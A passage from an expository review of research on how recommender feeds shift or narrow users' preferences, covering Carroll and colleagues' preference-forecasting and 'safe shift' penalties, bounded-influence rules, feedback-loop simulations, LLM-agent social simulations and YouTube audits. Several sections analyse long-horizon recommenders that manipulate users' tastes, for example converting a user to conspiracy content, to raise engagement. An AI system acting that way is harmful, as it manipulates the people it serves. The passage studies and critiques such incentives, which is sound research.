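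In both simulations, the researchers wrote by hand the rule for how users change. A platform that wants to know whether its own users would change this way needs to learn the rule from data.

### From logs to simulated futures

Carroll and colleagues start with logs of what each user saw and chose. They call the set of items on offer at one time a slate. As in Dean and Morgenstern's model, the inner product u·x of a user's preferences u and an item x measures how much the user values the item, and here it also measures engagement.

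Logs contain choices but no preferences, so the method needs a choice model, which is an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. Here, the chance of choosing an item is proportional to

(the item's share of the slate) × e^(β·u·x)

A higher β means that users pick their favourites more consistently.

The preferences inferred from a user's choices can depend heavily on β. Suppose preferences and items are directions on a circle, and a slate contains equal amounts of content at 0° and 90°. A user picks the content at 0° in 73% of cases. Preferences at 0° would explain this if β is 1, but preferences at 35° would explain it just as well if β is 4, because a more consistent user needs only a mild leaning toward the content at 0° to produce the same choices.

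Data from other slates could help separate the two explanations, but Carroll and colleagues accept that different preferences can sometimes predict exactly the same choices. They consider some assumption of this kind almost unavoidable. In their tests, a moderately wrong choice model did little damage. It also made choices harder to predict, which a platform could notice.

The next step is to train a neural network that takes a user's past slates and choices and outputs a probability distribution over their current preferences. The choice model turns this distribution into a prediction of the next choice. Training adjusts the network until these predictions give high probability to the choices users made. If preferences change in a regular way, learning the pattern improves the predictions, so the network can learn a state update without anyone writing an equation for it.

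To forecast the effect of a new policy, the software lets the policy pick a slate, uses the network to draw a plausible choice by the user, adds both to the user's history and repeats. Many such runs give a forecast of how preferences would spread out or converge over time.

The old feed may already have changed existing users' preferences, so Carroll and colleagues trained two more networks. One estimates a user's initial preferences from their later choices, and the other simulates how those preferences would have developed if a different policy had been used from the start. These counterfactual estimates were somewhat less accurate than the forecasts.

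### Safe shifts

Even a perfect forecast of how preferences will change does not establish whether the change is bad. Carroll and colleagues name "safe shifts" that they have some trust in and penalize policies that depart from them, which avoids defining bad shifts directly. One candidate is no shift at all, so that users keep their initial preferences. The other is a "natural shift", which is how a user's preferences would develop under a random feed.

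For each safe shift, the penalty is the sum over time of

u·x − u_safe·x

where x is the item the user chose under the new policy, u is the user's preferences at that point, and u_safe is what those preferences would have been under the safe shift. The penalty is large when users enjoy items that they wouldn't have enjoyed otherwise.

Write E for total engagement, I for the value of the same items by initial preferences, and N for their value by random-feed preferences. A policy that maximizes engagement minus both penalties, with weights a and b, maximizes

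E − a(E − I) − b(E − N) = (1 − a − b)·E + a·I + b·N

All three values count equally when a and b are both one third. Carroll and colleagues used this mixture to hedge between different ideas of what is good for the user.

The formula penalizes a type of content rather than preference shifts themselves. If a user's preferences move from 0° to 60° and the user then chooses an item at 30°, the item has a match of 0.87 with both the old and new preferences, so the penalty is zero despite the large shift. Carroll and colleagues say that other measures of distance could replace this one.

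### A test in which manipulation pays

Nobody can observe real users' preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. Preferences are again directions on a circle, and the users' preferences start near 130°. The simulated users tend to adopt preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy, and they expect the next slate to contain a larger share of whatever is most common in the current one. If a slate is 60% sport and 40% news, they expect the next to be 77% sport.

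Users choose more consistently at two places on the circle than in the surrounding areas, with a β of 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°. If the feed offers everything equally, a user at 80° picks items with an average match of 0.45, compared with 0.86 for a user at 270°. Moving someone from 80° to 270° therefore nearly doubles engagement.

Carroll and colleagues first trained and scored each policy with direct access to the simulated users. The table gives total scores per user, averaged over 1,000 runs. The sums are from the paper, and rounding makes them differ slightly from what the entries add up to.

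| Policy | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon policy raised engagement by 31%, but the items users chose were worthless on average when judged by their initial preferences. The policy moved users' preferences to near 270°, whereas most would have drifted toward 80° with a random feed. An item at 270° has a match of −0.77 with preferences at 130°. The myopic policy moved preferences in the same direction, but less strongly.

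The penalty reversed most of this. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss in engagement as slight, but the penalized long-horizon policy produced 8% less engagement than the ordinary myopic policy and 30% less than the unpenalized long-horizon policy. A platform that already used long-horizon training would probably not consider a 30% loss slight.

The penalized myopic policy did better than the ordinary one on all four measures, including engagement. This is possible because a myopic policy doesn't maximize total engagement. However, Carroll and colleagues consider the penalized policy's behaviour somewhat arbitrary, so the gain may not carry over to other settings.

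Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which a long-horizon policy would act on its incentive to manipulate users. The simulated users also have to choose something from every slate and can't get annoyed and leave. The test can therefore show whether the method detects and reduces manipulation when manipulation increases the policy's reward, but it doesn't measure how often that is the case on real platforms.

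### How well the forecast worked

A real platform would have to rely on the learned network for both training and scoring. Carroll and colleagues trained their network on simulated logs of 10,000 users with ten choices each, setting aside a quarter of the users to check it. The network's only inputs were slates and choices. They then used it to score the two long-horizon policies from the previous table.

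| Measure | Unpenalized, true | Unpenalized, forecast | Penalized, true | Penalized, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 7.49 | 5.58 | 5.28 | 5.42 |
| Value by initial preferences | −0.08 | 1.28 | 6.21 | 5.57 |
| Value by random-feed preferences | −1.09 | 2.05 | 4.57 | 3.88 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 8.91 | 16.05 | 14.87 |

The forecast correctly ranked the penalized policy well above the unpenalized one, but it overestimated the unpenalized policy's score, at 8.91 against a true 6.33. More seriously, the separate measures show that the network missed much of the manipulation it was supposed to detect. It predicted that dropping the penalty would raise engagement by 0.16, when the true gain was 2.21. It also wrongly predicted that the feed would still score clearly positive under users' initial preferences.

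One likely reason is that users who had moved far from their starting point were rare in the logs. Half of the logs came from a feed that picked at random among slates that each focused on one kind of content, and the other half came from a feed that showed an even mixture 80% of the time. Neither feed was designed to push users in a consistent direction, so the network had to extrapolate when predicting the effects of a policy that was.

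In another respect, these logs were unusually helpful, because the feeds that produced them didn't adapt to the user. A real platform's old algorithm has usually chosen items because it predicted the user would like them, which makes it harder to separate the feed's effect from the user's existing tastes. The half of the logs with mostly even mixtures also closely resembled the random feed that defines natural shifts, so the network had plenty of relevant data for that baseline.

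The network worked better as a training tool. Carroll and colleagues trained two more long-horizon policies entirely on users simulated by the network, then scored them on the true simulated users. The penalized policy scored 15.52, close to the 16.05 achieved with direct access to those users, while the unpenalized one scored 3.36. The network's forecasts were 15.15 and 7.17, respectively, so the penalized policy again ranked higher.

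The forecasts ranked the two penalized policies in the wrong order, scoring the one trained inside the network higher (15.15 to 14.87) although its true score was lower. This is a common risk when the same model is used to train and evaluate a policy, because the policy can exploit the model's errors. A platform could reasonably use such forecasts to reject a policy that scores much worse than another, but not to choose between policies with similar scores or to estimate how far users' preferences would shift.

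Carroll and colleagues did not test their method on real users. They expect real users' preferences to change in more complicated ways, and they expect that predicting those changes will require more data, from more varied policies. Lankireddy and colleagues mention another method that learns about preference changes from data, published by Wang and others in 2023, but it deals mainly with changes caused by outside factors rather than by the recommendations.

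A platform could test part of a forecast by launching the new feed to a small random group of users and comparing their choices with the predicted ones. Accurate predictions would support the model but wouldn't prove that its estimated preferences were right, because the same choices could fit different preferences, such as those at 0° and 35°.

### Which baseline makes a shift unwanted

The scores also depend on whose preferences count. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compared eight possible answers for AI systems that can change what people want, including recommenders. One of their examples is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Each conspiracy item is worth −100 by Bob's original preferences and +100 by his new ones.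 If the system shows him three, the total depends on which preferences judge them:

| Preferences used to judge the three items | Total |
|---|---|
| Bob's initial preferences | −300 |
| The preferences he would have had without the system | −300 |
| His preferences at each moment | +100 |
| His final preferences | +300 |

A long-horizon recommender trained on engagement in effect scores each item by Bob's preferences at that moment. It shows the first item despite the loss because the later items more than make up for it.

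Shortening the horizon would protect Bob, because the total after two items is zero. But Carroll and colleagues point out that a short horizon makes other kinds of influence more attractive, such as the clickbait that the myopic policy chose in the earlier video example. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. No single horizon removes every incentive to influence users, so the choice of baseline still matters.

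**Initial preferences** predate the new feed, so it can't have influenced them. A platform that judges its feed by them gains nothing if Bob comes to like conspiracy theories. But people often have good reasons to change. If Bob had joined as a conspiracy theorist and later lost interest, a platform that served his initial preferences would try to revive that interest.

Such a policy can also change people in ways they come to dislike. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that served his initial preferences would push him to become a poet and keep him one even though he was unhappy. Judging by initial preferences therefore differs from Dean and Morgenstern's goal of stationary preferences, under which the change in the man's preferences would count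 as a failure.

A **random feed** baseline accounts for preference changes that would happen anyway. If someone would also have become interested in politics under a random feed, a platform needn't treat the new interest as its own doing. This baseline is also practical for the 2022 method, because a platform can give some users a random feed and collect data from them.

But a random feed has effects of its own. In Rossi and colleagues' model of news readers, it pulls everyone toward the centre. It also reflects whatever creators upload, so if most uploads are clickbait, "natural" preferences are those of someone who sees mostly clickbait. Carroll and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that the random feed was only a stand-in for their ideal, in which a user could see all the available content and had full control over how their preferences developed.

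Even an ideal version of this baseline would count some improvements as departures from a safe shift. For example, a feed might prevent someone from developing an addiction to gambling videos that they would naturally have developed, leaving them better off.

The user's **later endorsement** is a suitable standard when people learn. Someone who grows to love physics lectures can judge them better afterwards, and may be glad that the feed kept showing them. But successful manipulation also produces endorsement. Converting Bob counts as a success by his final preferences, even if the system shows him only a single item.

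A platform could make endorsement more informative by asking two groups whether they approve of how the new feed changed its users' tastes. One group would be users who had the new feed, and the other would be similar users randomly kept on the old one. If both groups approve, the approval is unlikely to be just a product of the feed. If only the first group approves, the platform has learned little, because we would expect this result whether the feed manipulated users or helped them learn something valuable.

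Carroll and colleagues' 2024 proposal takes a similar idea much further, permitting a policy only if the user would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing under every set of preferences they could end up with. This rules out converting Bob, but in his case it also rules out everything except doing nothing. The rule is even harder to apply to a recommender, because someone must first decide whether "nothing" means a random feed, a chronological one or an empty page.

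The mathematics can't determine which baseline is right. Carroll and colleagues show that the equations for Bob could equally describe a change that most people would welcome. The numbers would be the same if the content were physics lectures that he dislikes at first instead of conspiracy theories.

For most feeds, it makes sense to treat comparisons with users' initial preferences and with a random feed as warnings. A policy that scores badly on both, as the unpenalized long-horizon policy did, needs a strong justification before launch, such as evidence that people asked for the change. A policy that scores well on both could still be worse than one that helped its users to develop.

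### A limit on total influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, suggest limiting the amount of influence instead of trying to decide which influence is good. Their "bounded influence" rule compares a user's expected preferences under the system with those under a reference policy:

gap(t) = distance between the two expected preferences at time t

The sum of the gaps over the whole period must stay below a budget B, and each gap must stay below a cap δ. The budget restricts sudden shifts more than gradual ones. If a feed immediately moves someone's preferences by 0.1 and holds them there for 20 steps, it uses 2.0 of the budget, but reaching the same gap in 20 equal steps would use only 1.05.

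Kanwal and Tran present the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula limits only the size of the gap. A cap of 0.1 allows both feeds in the example, although one makes the whole change at once. To limit the speed, the rule would have to cap the difference between one gap and the next.

Using expected preferences causes a more serious problem, because opposite changes can cancel out. In Rossi and colleagues' model, a reader who starts at zero is equally likely to end up at an average opinion of +0.45 or −0.45 under the personalized feed used earlier. The expected opinion is zero, the same as under a random feed, so the rule would measure no influence even though the feed is certain to push the reader to one side. Comparing the full range of possible outcomes, instead of their average, would fix this.

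The rule still needs a reference policy. Kanwal and Tran suggest this should depend on the setting. For example, an educational system might be compared with a human tutor. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing path involves harms such as addiction or violence. They combine the rule with others, including one that requires users to endorse the outcome later. They report no experiments and recommend no values for B or δ.

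A platform that adopted such a budget would have to forecast the gaps before launch. In the 2022 test, the learned network underestimated the effect of the policy that moved users furthest, so a platform relying on its forecasts could have approved that policy as within budget.

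## Simulations with fixed tastes: how feeds can narrow when nobody changes

A feed can make people's consumption narrower or more alike even if everyone's tastes stay the same. People choose from what they see, and the recommender then treats their choices as evidence of what they like. In a platform's logs, the result can look just like a preference shift.

Suppose 100 people choose between two songs. Sixty of them value song A at 0.8 and song B at 0.5, and the other forty value A at 0.5 and B at 0.8. People favour whatever the feed puts first, so the song in second place counts for only 57% of its value. If the feed puts each person's favourite first, 60 people play A and 40 play B.

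If the recommender instead puts the more popular song, A, first for everyone, all 100 play A. The 40 fans of B choose it because they compare 0.5 for A with 0.8 × 0.57 = 0.46 for B. The log then contains 100 plays of A and none of B, so a recommender retrained on it will put A first again. The average value of the song played falls from 0.80 to 0.68, though nobody's tastes have changed.

### Retraining on the feed's own output

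The 57% comes from an early simulation of this loop by Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. Each simulated community had 100 users with fixed tastes. The simulation multiplied each item's value by n^(−0.8), where n was the item's position in the feed. At every step, ten new items arrived and each user picked the item with the highest weighted value among those they hadn't yet consumed.

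Chaney and colleagues compared four common kinds of recommender, which ranked items by overall popularity, item attributes, friends' choices or matrix factorization. They also ran a random feed and an "ideal" feed that ranked items by their true value to the user. The ideal feed is a useful baseline because people with similar tastes should consume some of the same things.

To measure how alike users became, the study paired each user with the one the system identified as most similar. It then divided the number of items both had consumed by the number at least one of them had consumed. If two users have consumed ten items each and share four, the overlap is 4/16, or 0.25.

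When the recommenders trained only once, after 50 steps, overlap in what users consumed rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. When they retrained at every step after the first ten, overlap kept growing beyond the ideal level under all four recommenders, without a matching gain in value to users. Users who got less value tended to be the ones whose consumption had converged most. Retraining may not explain the whole difference, because the retrained recommenders also started with 10 steps of data instead of 50, and poor early estimates could have added to the convergence.

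Users becoming more alike is different from consumption concentrating on a few popular items. Matrix factorization and attribute matching made users about equally similar, but matrix factorization spread consumption more unequally across items. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues also found that weighting the training data to correct for the feed's influence could make users less alike and increase the value they got.

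### The diversity paradox

Some studies have found that recommenders widen what each person consumes while narrowing what the population consumes. These effects are compatible, though researchers call the combination the diversity paradox. If ten listeners each play a different artist, and a feed then leads them all to play the same five, each person plays five artists instead of one, but the group as a whole plays five instead of ten.

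In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) studied this with the purchase histories of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of the music service Last.fm. They trained eight recommenders on the first months of real data, then simulated 24 months of choices, retraining every month. The adoption rate is how often users follow the feed. At 0.2, users make one choice in five from the feed's 20 recommendations and the rest from their own list of 40% generally popular items, 40% items they often choose and 20% unfamiliar ones.

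The researchers measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when consumption is spread evenly across items and approaches 1 when nearly all of it goes to one. On Amazon, higher adoption generally concentrated total purchases. The effect was largest with the recommender SpectralCF, which raised the Gini coefficient for the whole population from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. When adoption rose from 20% to 80%, coffee purchases rose 36% and electrical outlet purchases fell 86%. On Last.fm, the collective changes were small. Individuals' consumption was more even at higher adoption rates, clearly on Last.fm but only slightly on Amazon.

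Over the 24 months, however, individuals' consumption became less even at every adoption rate. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop erodes individual diversity and that the apparent gains are illusory. But the decline also occurred at an adoption rate of zero, where nobody follows the recommendations, so the feed can't have caused it there. A more likely cause is that users' own lists favour things they have chosen before. The Gini coefficient also tends to rise as a history gets longer, since someone who has bought ten items once each scores 0 until they buy one of them again. Comparing different adoption rates in the same month better isolates the recommender's effect, and in that comparison individual diversity usually rose.

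The measure also ignores how many different items a person consumes. A listener who plays two artists 50 times each scores 0, while one who plays a favourite 50 times and 50 other artists once each scores 0.48 and so counts as less diverse.

Tastes aren't strictly fixed in this model, because a product that someone first bought on the feed's recommendation can later appear on their own list. But at full adoption, users pick only from the feed, with probabilities set by the recommender's scores, so the rise to 0.95 requires no change in anyone's taste.

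### A world without a recommender

Chang and Ugander (2021), in *To Recommend or Not?*, compared what people would choose with and without a recommender. Without one (the "organic" case), a user knows her own taste but can judge items only roughly, for example from trailers. With one, the system knows the items exactly but has only a rough estimate of the user's taste. In both cases, the user gets the item that seems closest to her taste. Everyone makes a single choice, so nobody learns or changes.

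Suppose tastes and items both follow bell curves centred on zero with a variance of 1, and the rough judgements have an error variance of 0.5. With an unlimited catalogue, a user at 0.75 who searches unaided picks an item that appears to be at 0.75. But most items are near the centre, so an item that looks this unusual is often a more ordinary one that she has misjudged. Its true position averages 0.75 × 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.5. The recommender's pick averages 0.75, because its errors about the user are equally likely to go either way.

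The results reverse if whoever is choosing uses shrinkage, a standard technique that improves uncertain estimates by pulling them toward the average. A user who does this picks an item that appears to be at 1.125, and its true position averages 0.75. A recommender that does it treats the user as more typical than she seemed, so its pick averages 0.5. For a large population, Chang and Ugander's formulas give:

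| Who chooses | Shrinkage | Average squared distance from taste | Variance of chosen items |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | No | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| User | Yes | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| Recommender | No | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Recommender | Yes | 0.33 | 0.67 |

With shrinkage, both worlds match people to items equally well, but the variance of people's choices is twice as high when they search for themselves. A platform that measured only match quality would miss this difference.

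Whether a recommender narrows consumption therefore depends on how people would search without it. If people searching alone don't correct for their errors, a recommender with shrinkage reduces the variance of consumption only from 0.78 to 0.67. If the recommender's error variance fell to 0.1, the variance of consumption would be 0.91, higher than with unaided search.

Chang and Ugander then simulated 300 users choosing among 2,514 films, with positions estimated from real MovieLens ratings. Moderate shrinkage again improved the matches in both worlds. More shrinkage made choices more varied in the organic world and less varied in the recommender world. The searches were simulated, and the organic users had no bestseller lists or friends to steer them toward the same films.

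### Language models as simulated users

Some researchers now simulate users with language models instead of equations. Each simulated user, or agent, has a written description of a person, and the language model generates that person's actions. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a network of 500 agents with descriptions based on a survey of American voters. Over 10,000 steps, the agents could write posts about news stories, repost other posts and follow one another. The agents got their political views at the start, and the published design has no step that updates them, so any division in the network comes from who follows whom.

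Across five runs, only about 8% of follows crossed party lines. The most-followed 10% of users had 75–80% of all followers, and 10% of posts received 90% of reposts. More partisan users had slightly more followers, but partisanship explained only about 1% of the variation in follower counts (correlation 0.11).

In Larooij and Törnberg's simulation, half of each agent's feed consisted of strangers' posts, selected because they had attracted many reposts. This is a simple engagement-based recommender, although Larooij and Törnberg present these problems as arising without a recommendation algorithm. They came closest to removing it in a version that showed the strangers' posts in chronological order. In that version, the largest following fell from 203 to 56 and the Gini coefficient for followers fell from 0.83 to 0.51, while the parties stayed just as separate. Engagement ranking therefore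 caused much of the inequality in attention in this simulation, but the partisan separation arose without it.

They tried five other interventions. Favouring posts with fewer reposts reduced inequality somewhat. Promoting posts from the other party, hiding follower and repost counts, and hiding biographies had little effect on any of the three problems. Promoting posts that a classifier rated as empathetic or well reasoned raised the share of cross-party follows to 13% and weakened the advantage of partisan users, but attention became slightly more concentrated. The rise in cross-party follows could be partly due to chance, because one of the five unmodified runs also reached 13%.

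The agents' descriptions, which listed people and groups each agent loves or hates, may have produced much of the separation. Michailidis and Santos (2026), in *The Challenge of Realistic Personas in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, reran the simulation with the full descriptions and found almost no cross-party follows, compared with 20–33% in Twitter data. Removing these lists and the agent's party from its instructions significantly increased cross-party follows, but removing them only from public profiles did not. They conclude that the language model treats the description as instructions. Their shorter descriptions aren't necessarily more realistic, though, since agents may favour their party less simply because their instructions don't name it.

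*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 studies and found that many validated their simulations by whether the behaviour looked plausible, or by measures only loosely tied to the mechanism in question. Language models can exaggerate group stereotypes, and it is hard to trace why they give a particular answer. They have also been trained on scientific papers, so a simulated network might form echo chambers because the model has learned that social networks do. That possibility weakens Larooij and Törnberg's own argument from the resemblance between their simulated network and real platforms.

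Results can also depend on trivial details. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave agents in a cooperation game the same personality as either a paragraph or a bulleted list. The list reduced cooperation by 76 percentage points with GPT-5.2, but the format made only about 1 point of difference with DeepSeek-V3.2. They also simulated a social network in which they held every agent's opinion fixed. Lengthening the feed from five posts to ten raised the share of interactions between like-minded agents from 54% to 57%, so a network can become slightly more of an echo chamber even when its agents can't change their minds.

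*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13,835 agents, each of which saw 40 posts at a time. News accounted for 1.1% of the agents' likes, comments, reposts and follows in an ordinary feed. The share rose to 7.6% when two news posts replaced random ones, and to 40.8% when those two posts also appeared near the top.

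Adding news had an effect in the same direction as in a field experiment on people, and of similar size after adjusting for how much news each study added. Li and colleagues didn't check the much larger effect of position against a field experiment. The agents read all 40 posts at once instead of scrolling, so I wouldn't assume that people respond to position as strongly.

### Same clicks, different explanations

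In that last simulation, the share of actions involving news rose 37-fold even though the agents' descriptions stayed the same. A platform has no such descriptions of real users, so it faces the identification problem again when it tries to tell whether their tastes have changed.

Consider three users who each see 100 videos a week, and whose clicks on political videos rise from 35 to 49.

Maya always clicks on 70% of the political videos she sees. The system initially estimates her rate at 50% and shows her 50 political videos a week. It then learns the true rate and shows her 70.

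Tom sees 70 political videos every week. He clicks on 50% of them at first and 70% later, because he has become more interested in politics.

Priya also sees 70 videos throughout, and her tastes don't change. She clicks on 90% of videos about local politics and 40% of those about foreign politics. The system learns this and raises the share of local videos from 20% to 60%. Her overall click rate therefore rises from 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50% to 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%.

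| Data | Maya | Tom | Priya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political clicks per week | 35 → 49 | 35 → 49 | 35 → 49 |
| Clicks per political video shown | 70% → 70% | 50% → 70% | 50% → 70% |
| Clicks per randomly chosen political video | 70% → 70% | 50% → 70% | 65% → 65% |
| Interest in politics, in a survey | Same | Higher | Same |

If the platform counts only clicks, it can't tell the three apart. If it also records what it showed them, it can identify Maya, because her click rate never changed. Chaney and colleagues recommend keeping such records for this reason. But Tom and Priya still look the same, because better selection within a category raises the click rate just as growing interest does. Splitting politics into local and foreign would distinguish them here, but the system might be learning something that no label captures, such as which presenters Priya likes.

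The platform can tell Tom's case from Priya's by reserving some slots for political videos drawn at random from a fixed pool, half local and half foreign in this example, and showing them in the same positions each time. Better selection can't affect which of these videos a user sees, so Priya's click rate on them stays at 65% while Tom's rises.

This takes a lot of data. With ten random videos in each period, chance alone would typically move one person's click rate by about 20 percentage points, as much as Tom's real change. Pooling 1,000 users would reduce the error in the average to less than one point, but users' opposite changes could then cancel out, as they did in the opinion polls discussed earlier.

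Surveys help because people might click on more randomly chosen videos for reasons other than taste, such as more tempting thumbnails. The platform could ask the same users about their interest in politics before and after. People don't always report their interests accurately, so a rise in both clicks and reported interest would be better evidence of a preference shift than a rise in either one. Carroll and colleagues' method for inferring preferences from logs doesn't need a survey, but it relies on an assumption about how preferences lead to choices.

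Even then, the platform would know only that Tom had changed, not whether his feed caused the change. To find that out, it would have to randomly assign similar users to either his kind of feed or a different one, then show both groups the same random videos and give them the same survey.

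## YouTube experiments that separate the algorithm from the user

Researchers outside YouTube can't change its algorithm, but they have found two ways to estimate what different recommendations would do. One is to run bots that copy a real viewer's history and then choose videos differently. The other is to build a site that looks like YouTube, alter its recommendations and recruit people to use it. Bots can only measure what the algorithm recommends, while an experiment with people can also measure whether their opinions change.

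### Bots that copy a viewer

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) draws on the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans from October 2021 to December 2022. The researchers selected 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each, 32 from centrist viewers and 93 from viewers of far-right news. They oversampled far-right histories because these made up only 1.12% of those available.

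For each history, four bots logged in to separate accounts and watched the person's first 60 videos, which gave YouTube the same information about all four. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three each followed a different fixed rule for their next 60. One played the top video in the sidebar, another played a random video from the top 30 in the sidebar, and the third played a random video from the top 15 on the homepage.

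Each video got a partisan score based on its channel. The scores average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.08, and positive scores are to the right. The researchers then calculated

preference = score of the person's videos − score of the rule-following bot's videos

| Bot's rule | Preference | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Top sidebar video | 0.029 | 0.027 to 0.032 |
| Random sidebar video | 0.016 | 0.013 to 0.019 |
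| Random homepage video | 0.047 | 0.045 to 0.050 |

People therefore watched more partisan content than the bots that relied on recommendations. The difference was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right content in a person's history. Far-left viewers showed a similar pattern. The figures in the table are constant terms from a regression that also includes viewing history, so they are average differences only if the researchers centred the history variables, and the printed equation doesn't show whether they did.

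A second experiment measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations stop reflecting an old interest. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. Within about 30 more videos, their sidebar recommendations looked like a centrist's. The homepage also became neutral on average after about 30 videos, but a few far-right videos still appeared after 90. Starting with 120 far-right videos instead of 30 slowed the change on the homepage but not in the sidebar. In Rossi and colleagues' model, by contrast, the recommender gives old clicks as much weight as new ones, which makes it easier for a few early chance clicks to determine what the feed shows from then on.

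Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewing mostly reflects people's own preferences and that recommendations, if anything, have a moderating effect. The first conclusion needs some care, because the method can attribute viewing to a person's preference even when the recommender supplied every video. Suppose 5 of the 15 videos on a homepage are far-right. A bot that clicks at random watches a far-right video a third of the time, while a person who clicks only on those five watches nothing else. The method would count the difference as the person's preference.

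The method also can't show where a preference came from. If years of recommendations had moved someone to the right, that shift would already be part of the history the bots copied, and the calculation would attribute it to the person. The experiment is still good evidence that YouTube wasn't pushing far-right viewers further right at the time.

It also covers only the algorithm of early 2023. YouTube had changed its recommender in 2019 and said this cut watch time of "borderline" content and harmful misinformation by 50–70%. The bots fit months of viewing into two or three days and copied only what people had watched on YouTube. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking* (2026) points out that YouTube may also use people's visits to news websites that include Google services, and such bots leave those visits out.

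### The amplification paradox

Earlier audits had found that bots that blindly followed recommendations were shown increasingly partisan or conspiratorial videos. Yet real browsing records suggested that people mostly found extreme videos in other ways. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2022), which tracked 1,181 Americans in the second half of 2020, the main routes to these videos included channels that people already subscribed to and links from other websites.

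Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, asked why an algorithm that favours extreme content wouldn't drive people to watch it. They simulated 600 users with fixed tastes and 600 videos on five topics, from far left to far right. The centre topic has 200 videos and wide appeal. The far-left and far-right topics have 75 each, and few users value them highly. For each user, the recommender finds the ten others with the most similar viewing histories and scores each video by how many of them have watched it, giving closer matches more weight. It then shows the user 20 videos.

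Blind users pick one of the 20 at random, as an audit bot would. Selective users pick with probability

value of the video to the user ÷ total value of the 20 videos shown

Suppose 3 of the 20 videos are far-right, and a centrist values each of them a tenth as much as each of the others. A blind user picks a far-right video 15% of the time, but the selective centrist does so only 1.7% of the time. Selective users' histories therefore contain fewer far-right videos, which makes the recommender less likely to suggest them again.

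In the simulation, blind users saw more and more extreme content wherever they started. For those who started with one far-right video, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% over 20 steps. Selective centrists rarely saw or chose extreme videos. No group of selective users watched extreme videos more often than it would have by choosing from the whole catalogue in proportion to value, and by that baseline the recommender reduced extreme viewing.

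The result depends on how niche a topic is, not on its politics, so it could also happen with videos about Japanese carpentry. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tried only one set of parameters and compared the model to an existence proof. The model shows that the audits and the browsing records can both be right, but it doesn't measure how much audits overstate viewing on YouTube.

The model also only partly fits the later bot experiment. In the model, selective far-right users chose little more far-right content than blind users did, but in the experiment, real far-right viewers watched much more partisan content than the bots that took over from them.

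Researchers are still studying which political content YouTube favours. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) examines its news recommendations during the 2022 French presidential campaign and considers the hypothesis that the algorithm is more likely to recommend videos by politicians from parties at the extremes. Even if the hypothesis is correct, the model gives a reason why viewers wouldn't necessarily watch more of these videos.

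### A YouTube-like site with altered recommendations

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 recruits and more than 130,000 altered recommendations. The first experiment was about gun control and the other three about the minimum wage. All four used real YouTube videos. In the first three, the recommendations also came from YouTube, though the researchers filtered them by topic and political side.

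Those three experiments tested filter bubbles, feeds that keep offering content similar to what someone has watched. Each participant saw a starting video and then chose from four recommendations, up to four times. In the slanted condition, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video just watched, and in the balanced condition two did. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, while moderates got a liberal or conservative one at random. Participants answered questions about the issue a week before the session and again right after it. The researchers averaged the answers into an index from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

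The slanted feed raised the liberal share of the videos liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the liberal share of the videos conservatives chose by 12 points. Someone clicking at random would have shifted by about 12 points, so these shifts could have happened without any change in taste.

The 12-point figure also shows how mild the slant was. A user who clicks at random has a 75% chance of choosing a video on the starting video's side at the first choice. But the recommendations follow the latest video, so one click on the other side makes them favor that side. The chance falls to 62.5%, 56% and 53% at the next three choices, for an average of 62% across all four, compared with 50% in the balanced condition.

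Over four choices, a shift of 6 to 12 points amounts to a quarter to a half of a video. Sessions averaged 23 minutes for up to five videos, so the slanted feed switched roughly one to two minutes of viewing from one side to the other. Liu and colleagues defend the length of their sessions by noting that the median exposure in a decade of comparable experiments in the same journal was 101 seconds. But many persuasion experiments compare seeing a message with not seeing it. By that standard, the slanted and balanced feeds differed by about as much as a typical treatment, even though the sessions were more than ten times as long as the median exposure.

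### Small effects on opinion

The slanted feed had no statistically significant effect on most groups' attitudes to the issue. Among conservatives in the gun-control experiment, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its effect was 0.04 on the index. An effect that large would be equivalent to 16% of them moving one step to the right on every five-point question.

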